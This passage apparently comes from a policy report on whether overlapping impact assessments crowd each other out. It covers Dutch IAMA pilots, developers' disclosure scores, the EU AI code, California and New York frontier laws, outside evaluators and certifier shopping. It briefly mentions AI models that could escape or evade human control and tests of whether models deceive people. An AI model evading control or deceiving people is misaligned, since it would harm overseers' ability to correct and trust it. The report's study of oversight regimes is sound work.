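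Straatman and colleagues collected opinions about the instrument but did not track what organisations did to their algorithms afterwards, so the number altered or abandoned is unknown. Participants who had been sceptical came away positive, and one said that the sessions had revealed things the organisation needed to act on. In some cases, the group found no threat to fundamental rights but saw ethical problems serious enough to take the case back to those responsible. Nearly all the pilots assessed existing algorithms, which are expensive to change. Straatman told the Dutch government's *FRAIA in Action* (2024) that the exercise often remains a one-off, but cited Rotterdam as a good exception. The city screens every algorithm first, and a named person must sign off the results.

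The organisers originally wanted only municipalities, but too few joined, so they opened the pilots to other public bodies. Several organisations were eager to take part but were too short-staffed to find time before 2024. The sample therefore leaves out the overstretched offices where crowding out would be most likely. The great majority of participants said that doing both an IAMA and a DPIA was redundant because many of the questions overlap.

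In a review commissioned by the interior ministry, Blijden, Smeets and van der Reijt (2026) examined ten completed IAMAs from five public bodies, along with six privacy assessments. They rated the 570 IAMA answers as complete, sufficient or incomplete, except for a small number that were illegible or irrelevant. Four IAMAs were good, but the other six contained many incomplete or irrelevant answers, often just a few keywords.

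| Part of the IAMA | Questions | Incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|
| Why: the problem, public values and legal basis | 8 | 27% |
| What: the data and the algorithm | 23 | 39% |
| How: use and effects | 19 | 18% |
| Human rights | 7 | 35% |

All six privacy assessments were reasonable to excellent. Blijden and colleagues saw no sign that they affected the quality of the IAMAs, and a thorough privacy assessment could accompany a hasty IAMA. This is some of the only evidence from reading two kinds of AI assessment side by side, and it does not suggest that a new assessment makes an older one worse. If anything, the privacy assessments, which are the older kind, were better than the IAMAs.

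Several explanations fit that pattern. The DPIA is compulsory and the IAMA was not, so Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a busy office to favour the DPIA. Privacy officers can also consult years of guidance from data protection authorities, whereas most of the five bodies had no human rights lawyer and did not know what a good answer looked like. The offices also chose which documents to send, and only five of the dozens of organisations the ministry invited responded. From December 2027, Article 27 will make a similar assessment compulsory for many of these bodies. That will remove one explanation, though expertise will take longer to catch up. If human rights assessments improve quickly then, the main thing missing was a legal obligation. If DPIAs decline at the same time, there will at last be evidence of crowding out.

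The respondents did describe one small way in which the two assessments interfere. They often had to put the same information in both, and sometimes left the answer out of one. Blijden and colleagues credited an IAMA answer if they found it in the privacy documents, so the 39% in the table would have been higher without those documents. These omissions do no harm to a reader who has both files, but they matter more when the privacy answer covers only part of the question. For instance, when asked about bias in the data, several offices wrote about its general quality, which is different from bias because an office can have accurate records about every jobseeker and still have very few from recent immigrants.

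### What model developers report

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the largest review of developers' own reporting. The researchers examined 186 reports that developers published at a model's release and 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders, and interviewed ten people at companies and non-profit developers. They looked for coverage of seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

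On each subject, a report scored 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result properly. For environmental and financial costs, information on hardware or resource use also counted. The scores measure how much a developer disclosed, not how well it tested, so a developer that ran excellent tests but kept them secret would score 0.

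Developers' own reporting averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for outside evaluations. These yearly figures combine the quarterly averages that Reuel and colleagues published for developers' release reports.

| Year (models) | Sensitive content | Bias | Environment | Privacy | Labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (17) | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| 2023 (38) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
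| 2024 (74) | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 2025 to September (47) | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

Reporting on environment, privacy and labour was near zero by 2025. Environmental reporting had collapsed. Labour reporting had gone from poor to negligible, and 171 of the 186 reports never mentioned labour. Privacy reporting was always close to zero, so nothing after 2022 can have crowded it out of these reports.

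Some of the environmental decline reflects a change in who was releasing models. Early releases included academic projects, which tended to report energy use, while later ones came mostly from companies. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual developers. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models, OPT and the first two versions of Llama, but only vaguely for its latest. Bias scores did recover to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, but on a sample of only 11 models.

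### Did safety testing displace these subjects?

Over the same years, the leading developers began to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon or could escape human control, and their reports gave these tests more and more space. Reuel and colleagues did not examine whether this safety testing caused the decline. They left out joint reports with safety evaluators such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute because these deal with other subjects, so their data contain no measure of safety testing.

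The timing suggests that safety testing did not displace environmental assessment. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.73 in the second quarter of 2023. Anthropic published the first of the big companies' safety frameworks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. The tests themselves started a little before the frameworks, but hardly early enough to explain the drop.

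Comparing developers supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. If safety testing took effort away from other assessments, the companies that do the most of it should disclose the least about everything else. Google had the highest average score, 1.30, while Mistral, which has published much less on catastrophic risks, averaged 0.32. OpenAI scored 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51, slightly below the industry average of 0.56. These companies differ greatly in size, and a rich one can afford both kinds of work, so the comparison cannot rule out that Anthropic would have scored higher with fewer safety tests.

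Reuel and colleagues' interviewees gave other reasons. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies would rather report nothing than look bad. Another said that their company was playing down bias in the current political climate. A third complained that bias depends too much on context to test in a base model. On labour, interviewees mentioned lack of attention and the difficulty of measurement. Several of these reasons would still apply if companies had more staff. One interviewee did cite a shortage of researchers to do social evaluations, which resembles divided effort, but did not say that researchers had been moved to safety work.

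A company interviewee said that developers often run an evaluation only if it helps to sell the product, affects the business or satisfies a regulator. Tests for sensitive content meet the commercial conditions, since a chatbot that insults customers embarrasses the companies that bought it, and developers covered this subject best. Frontier safety tests increasingly meet the regulatory condition. A legal duty to assess catastrophic risks could therefore widen the gap between subjects by increasing work on one without reducing work on the others. Attention would be unequal, but this would not be crowding out in the strict sense.

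Researchers could run the missing test with little effort by scoring the safety sections of the same 186 reports from 0 to 3 and checking, for each developer, whether social reporting fell most in the releases where safety reporting rose most.

### The EU code's list of risks

The risks regulators name may matter more than the ones developers choose to assess. The AI Act defines a "systemic risk" as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and can have widespread effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The Act leaves the details to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote for the Commission in four versions.

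| Version | The named risks | Fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Included large-scale discrimination beside weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and others | Partly on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Still included large-scale illegal discrimination | Partly on the main list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation | A separate list of risks for possible consideration |
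| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | One of five broad types that developers must work through when looking for further systemic risks |

So discrimination is no longer among the risks that every signatory must assess. Under the final text, a developer must still consider whether its model creates systemic risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination, privacy and freedom of expression, and assess any it identifies. But the developer decides whether it has identified one, whereas it must always assess the four named risks.

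There is a respectable legal case for the shorter list. The definition requires a risk to be specific to highly capable models. Help with making a pathogen meets that requirement easily, but discrimination does so less easily, because an old, small model can rank women below men just as readily as a new one. Critics of the change can argue that the same definition explicitly mentions fundamental rights. They can also argue that a bias in one popular model reaches every office that builds on it, including an employment service whose vendor never tested for it.

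Whether this was crowding out depends on the comparison. Against the December 2024 draft, fundamental rights clearly lost out to the other four. That draft never applied to anybody, however, and before the Code the EU had no rule that made developers look for discrimination in a general-purpose model at all. Even the weaker final duty is an addition. (A company can also sign only part of the Code, which changes what it has promised to do.)

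According to the European Commission, the Code also requires providers to give the people responsible for systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power. In terms of the hundred-hour example, this new duty brings its own budget, which should protect the developer's other assessments. But the company may find that budget by moving people from its fairness or privacy teams. A regulator that asked providers where the new staff had come from would learn more about crowding out than it could from reviewing finished reports.

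### California and New York

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments, including the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

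The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or a serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades its developer's or user's control.

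New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and legislators have since amended it to follow California's law closely. The act is set to apply from January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report serious incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

Neither law requires a frontier developer to assess bias, privacy, energy use or working conditions. A model that rated older jobseekers lower in every employment office in the country could harm millions of people without approaching the threshold. Other laws cover some of these harms, but they mostly regulate the employer or the public body, which has less information about the model. If developers evaluate what regulators require, these laws and the Code are likely to keep expanding reports on catastrophic risk but not reports on energy.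 The largest companies were already running such tests voluntarily, so the extra effort required of them may be small. A smaller company that crosses the revenue threshold next year will have to develop its tests from scratch, so comparing its reports from before and after would show the laws' effect more clearly.

### The same evaluators at several companies

Outside evaluators can limit the damage when developers disclose little, provided there are enough of them. For catastrophic risks, developers rely on a handful of organisations, including METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do on their own and how well companies control them. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff had access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. In mid-November, OpenAI's *Our first phase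 of embedded assessments* named the four groups OpenAI would host as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

METR would need 60 people to assign six to each of ten developers. People with the right skills can usually earn much more at the companies they would evaluate, so the supply probably grows slowly. But a busy evaluator doesn't prove there is a shortage. Evidence of crowding out would be an evaluator that turned away smaller developers, spent fewer days on each model or reported later once it had staff inside the two largest laboratories. METR dates its published evaluations and describes its methods, so researchers could check some of this from 2027.

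Sharing an evaluator also risks repeating the same error at each company, like the maintenance crew in Downer's example that made the same mistake on all three engines. If METR's tests miss some dangerous behaviour at Anthropic, they may well miss it at OpenAI, and two favourable reports would then give little more assurance than one. OpenAI's other three groups give some protection because they study models in different ways. For example, Apollo Research is known for testing whether models deceive people, and Goodfire examines their internal workings. Sharing an evaluator has benefits too, since a team that has seen how one company's monitoring fails knows where to look at the next.

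The shortage of safety evaluators is probably not drawing people away from work on bias. In the sources that Reuel and colleagues scored, outsiders contributed 1,388 results on sensitive content, 465 on bias and 386 on unequal performance. Many of these researchers are academics with no role in testing for weapons risks, but they lack information. Outsiders contributed 154 results on environmental impact and none on labour, because only the developer knows how much electricity it used and what it paid the people who labelled its data. Embedded evaluators might be able to see such records, but both companies invited them to look at safety. Adding one question about electricity and one about pay to their brief would take them a few days.

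## Records of firms choosing their rules, regulators or certifiers

Anthropic and OpenAI chose the evaluators they now host, and a firm with that choice could pick the most lenient one. It could also offer a voluntary promise when a government is considering a binding rule, or describe its product so that the rule doesn't apply. These moves are better recorded than a privacy officer's lost hours, because applications, signatures and registrations have dates. But the records rarely show why a firm acted, and most of these moves have an innocent explanation.

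### Hips, implants and their certifiers

A manufacturer that wants to sell a hip implant in the EU needs a certificate from a notified body, a private firm or institute that a national authority has approved for the job. The manufacturer chooses and pays the body, and a certificate from any notified body allows sales throughout the EU.

In October 2012 the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* tested this system with an invented manufacturer and an invented metal hip, modelled on a type that had harmed patients. Cohen (2012) reported in *How a fake hip showed up failings in European device regulation* that a Slovak notified body was prepared to approve the design. The sting showed that a lenient certifier was available, but not how many real manufacturers sought one. A small company might choose a body for other reasons, such as because it replies in the company's language, charges less or knows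 the product.

The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone and hid this from its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, one of the largest in Europe. This scandal did most to bring about reform, though it was not clearly a case of a firm shopping for a certifier.

From 2013, teams from the Commission and other countries joined national authorities in inspecting notified bodies. The number of bodies fell from about 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017, but some probably left because the work was no longer profitable, so the fall doesn't measure how many had been lenient. A 2017 regulation then barred manufacturers from applying to two bodies at once for the same device. It also made them disclose earlier applications that had been withdrawn or refused, which addresses the hidden rejections in Farhi, Lerner and Tirole's model. The AI Act has weaker rules. A provider must declare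 that it has not lodged the same application elsewhere, and notified bodies must tell one another about refusals, but neither rule covers a provider that withdraws just before a refusal.

Stricter certifiers also meant longer queues. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications under the new regulation and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. Legislators then postponed the deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Before closing a lenient AI certifier, an authority would have to consider who would take over its clients.

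### Credit ratings before the 2008 crisis

Credit rating agencies have left a much richer record, because anyone can check later whether a highly rated security defaulted. A security's issuer picks and pays the agencies that rate it. In the years before 2008, banks bundled loans into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), cut them into slices and sought the top rating, AAA, for the safest slices. Griffin and Tang (2012), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that one leading agency often made favourable adjustments beyond its own model. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated CDOs met only the agency's standard for the next grade down.

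Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, asked how issuers had obtained such AAA ratings. Slices rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than slices rated AAA by only one. If issuers had simply collected opinions and dropped the unfavourable ones, the slices with two ratings should have been safer, because neither agency had dissented. When a competitor used more lenient assumptions, an agency adjusted its own rating upwards. These adjusted ratings were later downgraded more often, which would not be expected if the agencies had been learning from a rival's better model.

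That finding matters more for crowding out than any count of shoppers, because one assessor's leniency made another's assessment worse. The same thing may have happened with company bonds. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as a third agency, Fitch, gained ground in a market that Moody's and S&P had dominated, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) attributed this link to differences between industries that also affected Fitch's market share. The dispute is still useful because it is about how good the older assessors were with and without the newer one, a comparison that researchers lack for AI assessments.

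### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Under the GDPR, a company that operates in several EU countries deals mainly with a lead data protection authority in the country of its main establishment. For Meta, Google, Apple and many others, that country is Ireland. Between 2020 and 2023, the European Data Protection Board settled nine disputes between a lead authority and its counterparts in other countries, and eight of them concerned Irish draft decisions.

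Critics have grounds for calling the Irish data protection authority soft. In December 2020 it proposed fining WhatsApp €30 million to €50 million, and after the European Data Protection Board intervened in 2021 it imposed €225 million. But by January 2025 it had also imposed about €3.5 billion of the €5.88 billion in GDPR fines across Europe, according to the law firm DLA Piper. That large share partly reflects which companies it supervises, so neither the WhatsApp case nor the total settles how strict it is.

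There is a strong case that the concentration in Ireland did not come from firms choosing their GDPR regulator. Apple came to Ireland in 1980, Google in 2003 and Facebook before 2010, attracted by low taxes and an English-speaking workforce. The Commission did not propose the GDPR until 2012.

Later moves are more suggestive. On 21 January 2019 the French authority fined Google €50 million. It had jurisdiction because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions. The next day, Google's Irish company took over responsibility for European users' data, as Google had announced the previous month. OpenAI made its Irish company responsible for European users in February 2024, while the Italian authority was investigating ChatGPT. A company might make such a change to escape a strict regulator, or just to deal with one regulator instead of 27, as the GDPR's one-stop shop is meant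 to allow.

Firms' choice of Ireland as their lead regulator would be crowding out if it weakened enforcement in other countries. In France, an overlapping law limited this effect. The cookie rules come from a separate directive that the GDPR's one-stop shop doesn't cover, so France's strict regulator could still use them to fine Google €100 million in December 2020 and another €150 million just over a year later.

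### Ethics in place of law

Wagner (2018), in *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*, argued that companies were promoting ethics partly as an easy alternative to legal rules. A government that can't agree on a law can announce principles, and a company can adopt them without risking a fine. Wagner proposed tests for telling serious commitments from evasive ones, including outside participation, independent oversight, a stable list of standards and a clear statement of how the commitments relate to the law. The last test is the most relevant here, because an ethics assessment takes away from a DPIA in law only when it is offered in place of one.

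*Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics* (Floridi, 2019) distinguishes "ethics shopping" from "ethics lobbying". Ethics shopping means picking principles from the many on offer to justify what an organisation already does. Ethics lobbying means using voluntary ethics to delay, weaken or avoid legislation. Organisations had many principles to choose from, as a review by Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. But only the lobbying would displace a legal duty, because a firm can shop among principles while fully obeying the law.

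Both arguments are about motive, and fewer documented cases support them than the literature suggests. The clearest case comes from outside AI. In 1998 the association of European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, and the European Commission accepted the promise in place of legislation. Emissions fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, well short of the target, and the EU adopted a binding law in 2009. The promise may therefore have delayed regulation by a decade, but it may also have led to some reductions while governments were still unwilling to legislate.

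In AI the record is mixed. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher on the European Commission's 52-member expert group on AI, complained in 2019 that the group had dropped its "red lines" under industry pressure. Two years later the Commission proposed an AI Act that bans several uses outright, so voluntary guidelines did not prevent binding law there. In the United States, OpenAI asked the federal government in March 2025 for a voluntary partnership that would also shield developers from state laws, and pointed to 781 state bills on AI. OpenAI was plainly offering a voluntary arrangement in place of binding rules, though one national scheme is also easier to follow than fifty state ones. It has since backed a federal bill that would make outside reviews compulsory, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

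In July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a bill on AI verifiers, listed four earlier bills that had at some stage required independent auditors but later lost that requirement. Two of the four became law without it, including SB 53, the frontier AI law. No AI audit requirement had yet become law in the state. Business groups had objected that AI auditing was a "virtually non-existent" profession without standards, and the committee concluded that the lack of a framework for auditing was the main obstacle. Technology trade associations also opposed SB 813, which was meant to build that framework. A shortage of qualified auditors would be a good reason to wait, but it was probably not their only concern.

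### Who signed the EU code

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but the AI Act duties behind it are binding. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign the code must show by other means that it complies with the Act. It can also sign at any time. Companies are therefore choosing how to prove compliance, which is a less serious escape than the one Wagner feared.

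Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) puts the number of early signatories at about 26. The European Commission's list in September 2026 had 21 full signatories, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The difference doesn't show that companies abandoned the code, because the Commission keeps updating the list, and the names matter more than the total. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. None of the leading Chinese developers is on the list either.

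*AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories to the code were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. A firm that always chose the lightest treatment should therefore have signed, but Meta did not. It may have judged the code's demands heavier than the scrutiny it would avoid by signing, or expected weak enforcement against everyone.

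The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter (The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*) and called the copyright provisions an overreach. xAI was selective, but it did not choose the least demanding option, because the safety chapter requires the most work and applies only to developers of the most advanced models. Signing it may have added little work for xAI, which was already writing a safety framework. xAI must still meet its legal duties on copyright and transparency, but without the easier way to prove compliance that the code offers.

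The AI Office's treatment of firms could show whether signing the code has consequences. If it questioned non-signatories more closely, firms that accepted the code's terms would get lighter supervision. If it treated all firms alike, they would gain very little by signing.

### The exemption for listed systems

Article 6(3) of the AI Act lets a provider treat a system on the Act's list of sensitive uses as not high-risk. It can do this if the system poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, and meets at least one of four conditions:

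- it performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning CVs into a standard format;
- it improves something a person has already finished, such as the wording of a letter;
- it spots where past decisions depart from a pattern, without replacing or swaying them unless a person properly reviews the matter;
- it only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating documents.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate someone, including their work or economic situation. The employment service's vendor therefore can't exempt a tool that scores jobseekers by how soon it expects each to find work, however it describes the tool. A calendar that orders appointments by length might be exempt from the high-risk rules, but one that puts the people it expects to stay unemployed longest at the top would not be.

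The provider alone decides whether a system qualifies for the exemption. The Act as adopted in 2024 requires it to document its reasons before sale, register the system in the EU database and give its reasons to any authority that asks. If the exemption applies, the provider avoids the conformity assessment. The provider's decision can therefore also free a customer, such as an employment service, from having to do a FRIA, though any duty to write a DPIA would remain.

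FRA warned in December 2025 that the Act's broad definitions could introduce loopholes. Riehle (2025), in *Assessing Fundamental Rights Risks in High-Risk AI Systems*, summarises FRA's concern that, in law enforcement, a generous reading of the exemption could let systems that substantially affect people's rights avoid the stricter safeguards. FRA also doubted that organisations assess themselves well, because they lack knowledge and may do the minimum.

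FRA's interviews better support the worry that firms misunderstand the rules than the worry that they evade them. The interviewee who mistakenly applied a data protection test to the AI Act's question made a convenient error, but nobody could have exploited the exemption by then because the high-risk rules did not yet apply. There is also room for disagreement about which systems are high-risk. When appliedAI, a German initiative, classified 106 business AI systems in 2023 under drafts of the Act, it found that 18% were high-risk and 42% were not, and could not tell for the other 40%.

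Environmental law has a clearer record of projects escaping a rule by falling outside its definition. Ireland used to require an environmental assessment for peat extraction only above 50 hectares. When the EU's Court of Justice examined this in 1999, nobody had ever carried out an assessment for peat extraction in Ireland, although machines were steadily destroying valuable bogs. The court ruled that Ireland had set its thresholds without regard to small projects that do great damage alone or cause serious damage together. Some extractors probably just had small plots, but the effect on the bogs was the same as if they had all been evading the rule. Regulators therefore have good reason to count exempted AI systems without waiting for proof of bad faith.

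### Competing private verifiers

Several American proposals would create a market in which AI developers could choose their verifier. The proposals share the idea of an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private body that a government licenses or designates to judge whether an AI system is safe enough. Fathom, the advocacy group that sponsored California's SB 813, wants a "competitive market of independent verifiers" and argues that they can keep pace with the technology better than a fixed statute can.

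Much depends on what a developer gains from a certificate. Under the original idea described in Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025), companies would opt in and receive some protection from lawsuits. The successive versions of the bill in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show how that protection shrank. At first, a certificate was a complete defence against claims for injury or damage. Next, it created a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could rebut. In the enacted text, a completed audit is relevant evidence in court but does not settle the case.

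The change improves the incentives considerably. When every certificate gives the same defence, a developer does best to hire the cheapest and most lenient verifier. If a judge can ask who did the audit and how, the developer has a reason to hire a verifier with a good reputation, as in Lerner and Tirole's model, where a lenient certifier persuades fewer people.

| Scheme | Who must be checked | Who chooses and pays | Main safeguards | Status in late 2026 |
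|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | Nobody; voluntary | The assessed firm | Market-rate fees that may not depend on the result; the state can suspend or end a designation | Signed in September; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | Developers of the largest models with over $500 million in yearly revenue, every year | The developer | Auditor must report conflicts of interest; public summary | Signed in July |
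| FRONTIER Act, audit | Large developers, every year | The developer | No financial ties; fees may not depend on the result | Bill before House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Very large developers, at least every six months | The developer | Federal licence that the government can revoke; reports go to the government and developer together | The same bill |

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) mentions the Illinois law and California's two new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors with standards for their independence. SB 813 takes effect on 1 January (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*), but its criteria for verifiers are due a year later.

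Other states have gone less far. Connecticut passed a voluntary pilot, according to Fathom, and the Virginia General Assembly's *CHAPTER 426* ordered a study, due on 1 November 2026, of verifiers and a possible licensing scheme. The FRONTIER Act went to committee on 23 July and was still there in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)).

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has the most detailed safeguards. A "large" developer, with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI over three years, must hire an auditor to check whether it follows its own safety framework. A "very large" developer, for which the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion, must also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether the framework is good enough. The second check matters because a company can fully comply with a weak framework.

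A verifier must lose its licence if the models it approved turn out to have inadequate protection against catastrophes, unless it identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The government may order an extra assessment at any time to check a verifier's findings, and Congress's auditors would report every year on whether verifiers were really independent. These provisions address part of the problem seen in Gujarat, where plants picked and paid their own auditors, who reported false readings.

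The schemes in the table adopt only part of the Gujarat reform. None of them stops developers from choosing and paying their own assessors, as the reform did for the plants. The federal government's power to order a second assessment is occasional and optional, whereas Gujarat's repeat readings were routine. The bill forbids result-dependent fees only for auditors. For verifiers, it leaves conflicts of interest to later regulations and sets no limit on how long a developer may keep the same one. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits except over deaths or serious injuries from wilful misconduct, which the plaintiff would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. The threat of losing their licence would therefore have to be the main check on verifiers.

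That threat may be weak in a small market. Few companies meet the higher threshold, so one client could provide most of a verifier's income. The government might also hesitate to revoke a licence if only two or three other verifiers could take over the clients, a problem familiar to device makers in Europe. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, considers the bill a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records that developers keep as they work.

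Anthropic's June 2026 proposal, reproduced by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, includes a remedy close to the one in Gujarat. Anthropic suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer. Pooled funding would remove evaluators' fear of losing a fee, but they would still fear losing the client unless someone other than the developer chose them.

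### When duties add up

Firms can forum shop only when satisfying one authority excuses them from the others. Suppose a strict authority stops 80% of faulty tools and a lenient one stops 30%. A vendor free to choose goes to the lenient one, so only 30% are stopped. If the vendor must satisfy both, at least 80% are stopped, and 86% if the two authorities make their mistakes independently. Adding a third authority that stops only 10% lowers the rate to 10% if the vendor can choose, but the rate stays at 80% or higher if the vendor must satisfy all three.

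A bank that uses AI to score loan applicants must complete both a DPIA and a FRIA, and a perfunctory FRIA doesn't release it from the data protection authority's questions. A public employment service has even less choice of regulator. The GDPR's one-stop shop does not cover public authorities carrying out their official tasks, so the service answers to its own country's data protection authority and can't relocate to get a different one. It also sends its FRIA results to the market surveillance authority in its own country. The FRONTIER Act would likewise require a very large developer to undergo both the audit and the verification.

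The arithmetic assumes that the strict authority keeps stopping 80%. A second duty could lower that figure by taking up the officer's time or getting reviewers used to accepting a tidy form. Those effects would be divided attention and paper compliance, and neither requires a firm to choose its rules, regulator or certifier.

Firms still have some limited choices. The bank can influence which country's data protection authority leads its supervision, and a vendor can argue that its tool is exempt. An employment service that fills its FRIA with cross-references is also treating one document as enough to meet two duties. The more readily authorities accept this, the closer the two duties come to being alternatives, and the authority that asks fewer questions could then set the standard for both.

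## Attempts to merge or coordinate assessments

Governments have sometimes merged several assessments into one, which provides before-and-after evidence. If separate regimes weaken one another by competing for the same hours, merging them should free up time and deepen the coverage of most subjects. But coverage of some subjects should become shallower if they lose out whenever they share a document with more influential ones. Few researchers have graded assessments both before and after a merger, so the older record often has to serve as a rough baseline.

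### One assessment for every Commission proposal

Before 2003, a European Commission official drafting a law might have had to assess its effects on business, the environment and gender equality separately. In 2002 the Commission announced a single assessment of economic, social and environmental effects to replace the separate ones.

The Institute for European Environmental Policy, a research group, reviewed the first year. It found that officials had completed 21 of the 43 planned assessments and had given economic effects much more attention than environmental or long-term ones. In 2010 the European Court of Auditors found that the assessments helped the Commission and legislators make decisions but still treated the three subjects unevenly.

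The merger probably deepened environmental assessment somewhat rather than crowding it out, though economic assessment gained more. Before the merger, a 1993 scheme required officials to put a green star on any proposal with significant environmental effects and then assess it, but they hardly ever did the assessments.

The merged assessment had no separate heading for fundamental rights, and could accommodate them only after the European Commission had provided specialists and a checklist. In 2011 guidance, the Commission advised officials to contact a specialist unit in its justice department early, and to invite the unit into the group steering the assessment if a proposal might raise questions about rights. Under a Commission checklist, officials choosing between two equally effective options should pick the one that intrudes less on rights. FRA contrasts this with national lawmaking,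 in which legislators often overlook the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

### Combined appraisals in English planning

English planning authorities have had to write a sustainability appraisal of their plans since 2004. The appraisal covers environmental, social and economic effects together, and until recently it also served as the strategic environmental assessment that EU law required. Many authorities wrote health, equality or other assessments as well. In *Should different impact assessment instruments be integrated?*, Tajima and Fischer (2013) examined how closely authorities tied these to the appraisal, based on whether they shared a procedure, a report and an assessor.

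Some integration made the assessments more effective. Too much, especially in the procedure, reduced each assessment's influence on decisions because the appraisal balanced that assessment's findings against other effects. Suppose a bypass scores −2 for health and +3 for jobs. The appraisal shows councillors a modest gain of +1, whereas a separate health assessment would show them the −2. Health loses influence even if the assessor spends just as long on it. The authorities compared had integrated to different degrees, so other differences between them may partly explain the result.

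North West England tried a combined toolkit of 12 questions. Burdett and White's *Integrating Strategic Assessments* reports Kidd and Fischer's earlier criticism that the toolkit was poorly suited to comparing alternatives, lacked transparency and risked losing focus on particular parts of a proposal. When the region later reviewed its spatial strategy, the planning authorities commissioned a sustainability appraisal and separate assessments of habitats, health, equality and rural effects. They may have had little choice about some of these, since the habitats assessment has its own legal basis.

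Some assessments are easier to combine than others. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a literature review, lists common groupings such as environment with health, and health with equality. These pairs share evidence. For example, an assessor who maps air pollution by neighbourhood already has much of the evidence needed to find out whether poorer residents breathe the most polluted air. The DPIA and the FRIA both describe the tool, but they share less of the evidence about harm.

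### Health and social effects inside environmental assessment

Environmental assessments originally included health and social effects, which specialists later split into separate assessments. Under US rules from 1978, social or economic effects alone did not require an impact statement, though a statement had to discuss them if they were linked to physical effects, so they were secondary from the start. In 2000, Anne Steinemann reported that more than half of 42 US impact statements did not mention health effects, and that the rest mostly concentrated on cancer risks from toxic substances. The statements covered pollution in depth but gave little attention to stress, diet, housing and income.

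A shared document can cover health in more depth if health specialists write that part. In 2007 Aaron Wernham described the first US impact statement to include a full health impact assessment, for oil development on Alaska's North Slope. Health experts worked with the local government and Iñupiat communities and considered, for example, whether drilling would disrupt hunting and so change what people ate, which an emissions specialist would be unlikely to ask. The health team used its own method, while the agencies still had only one statement to publish. This is a single case, however, and the local government was pressing hard for the health work.

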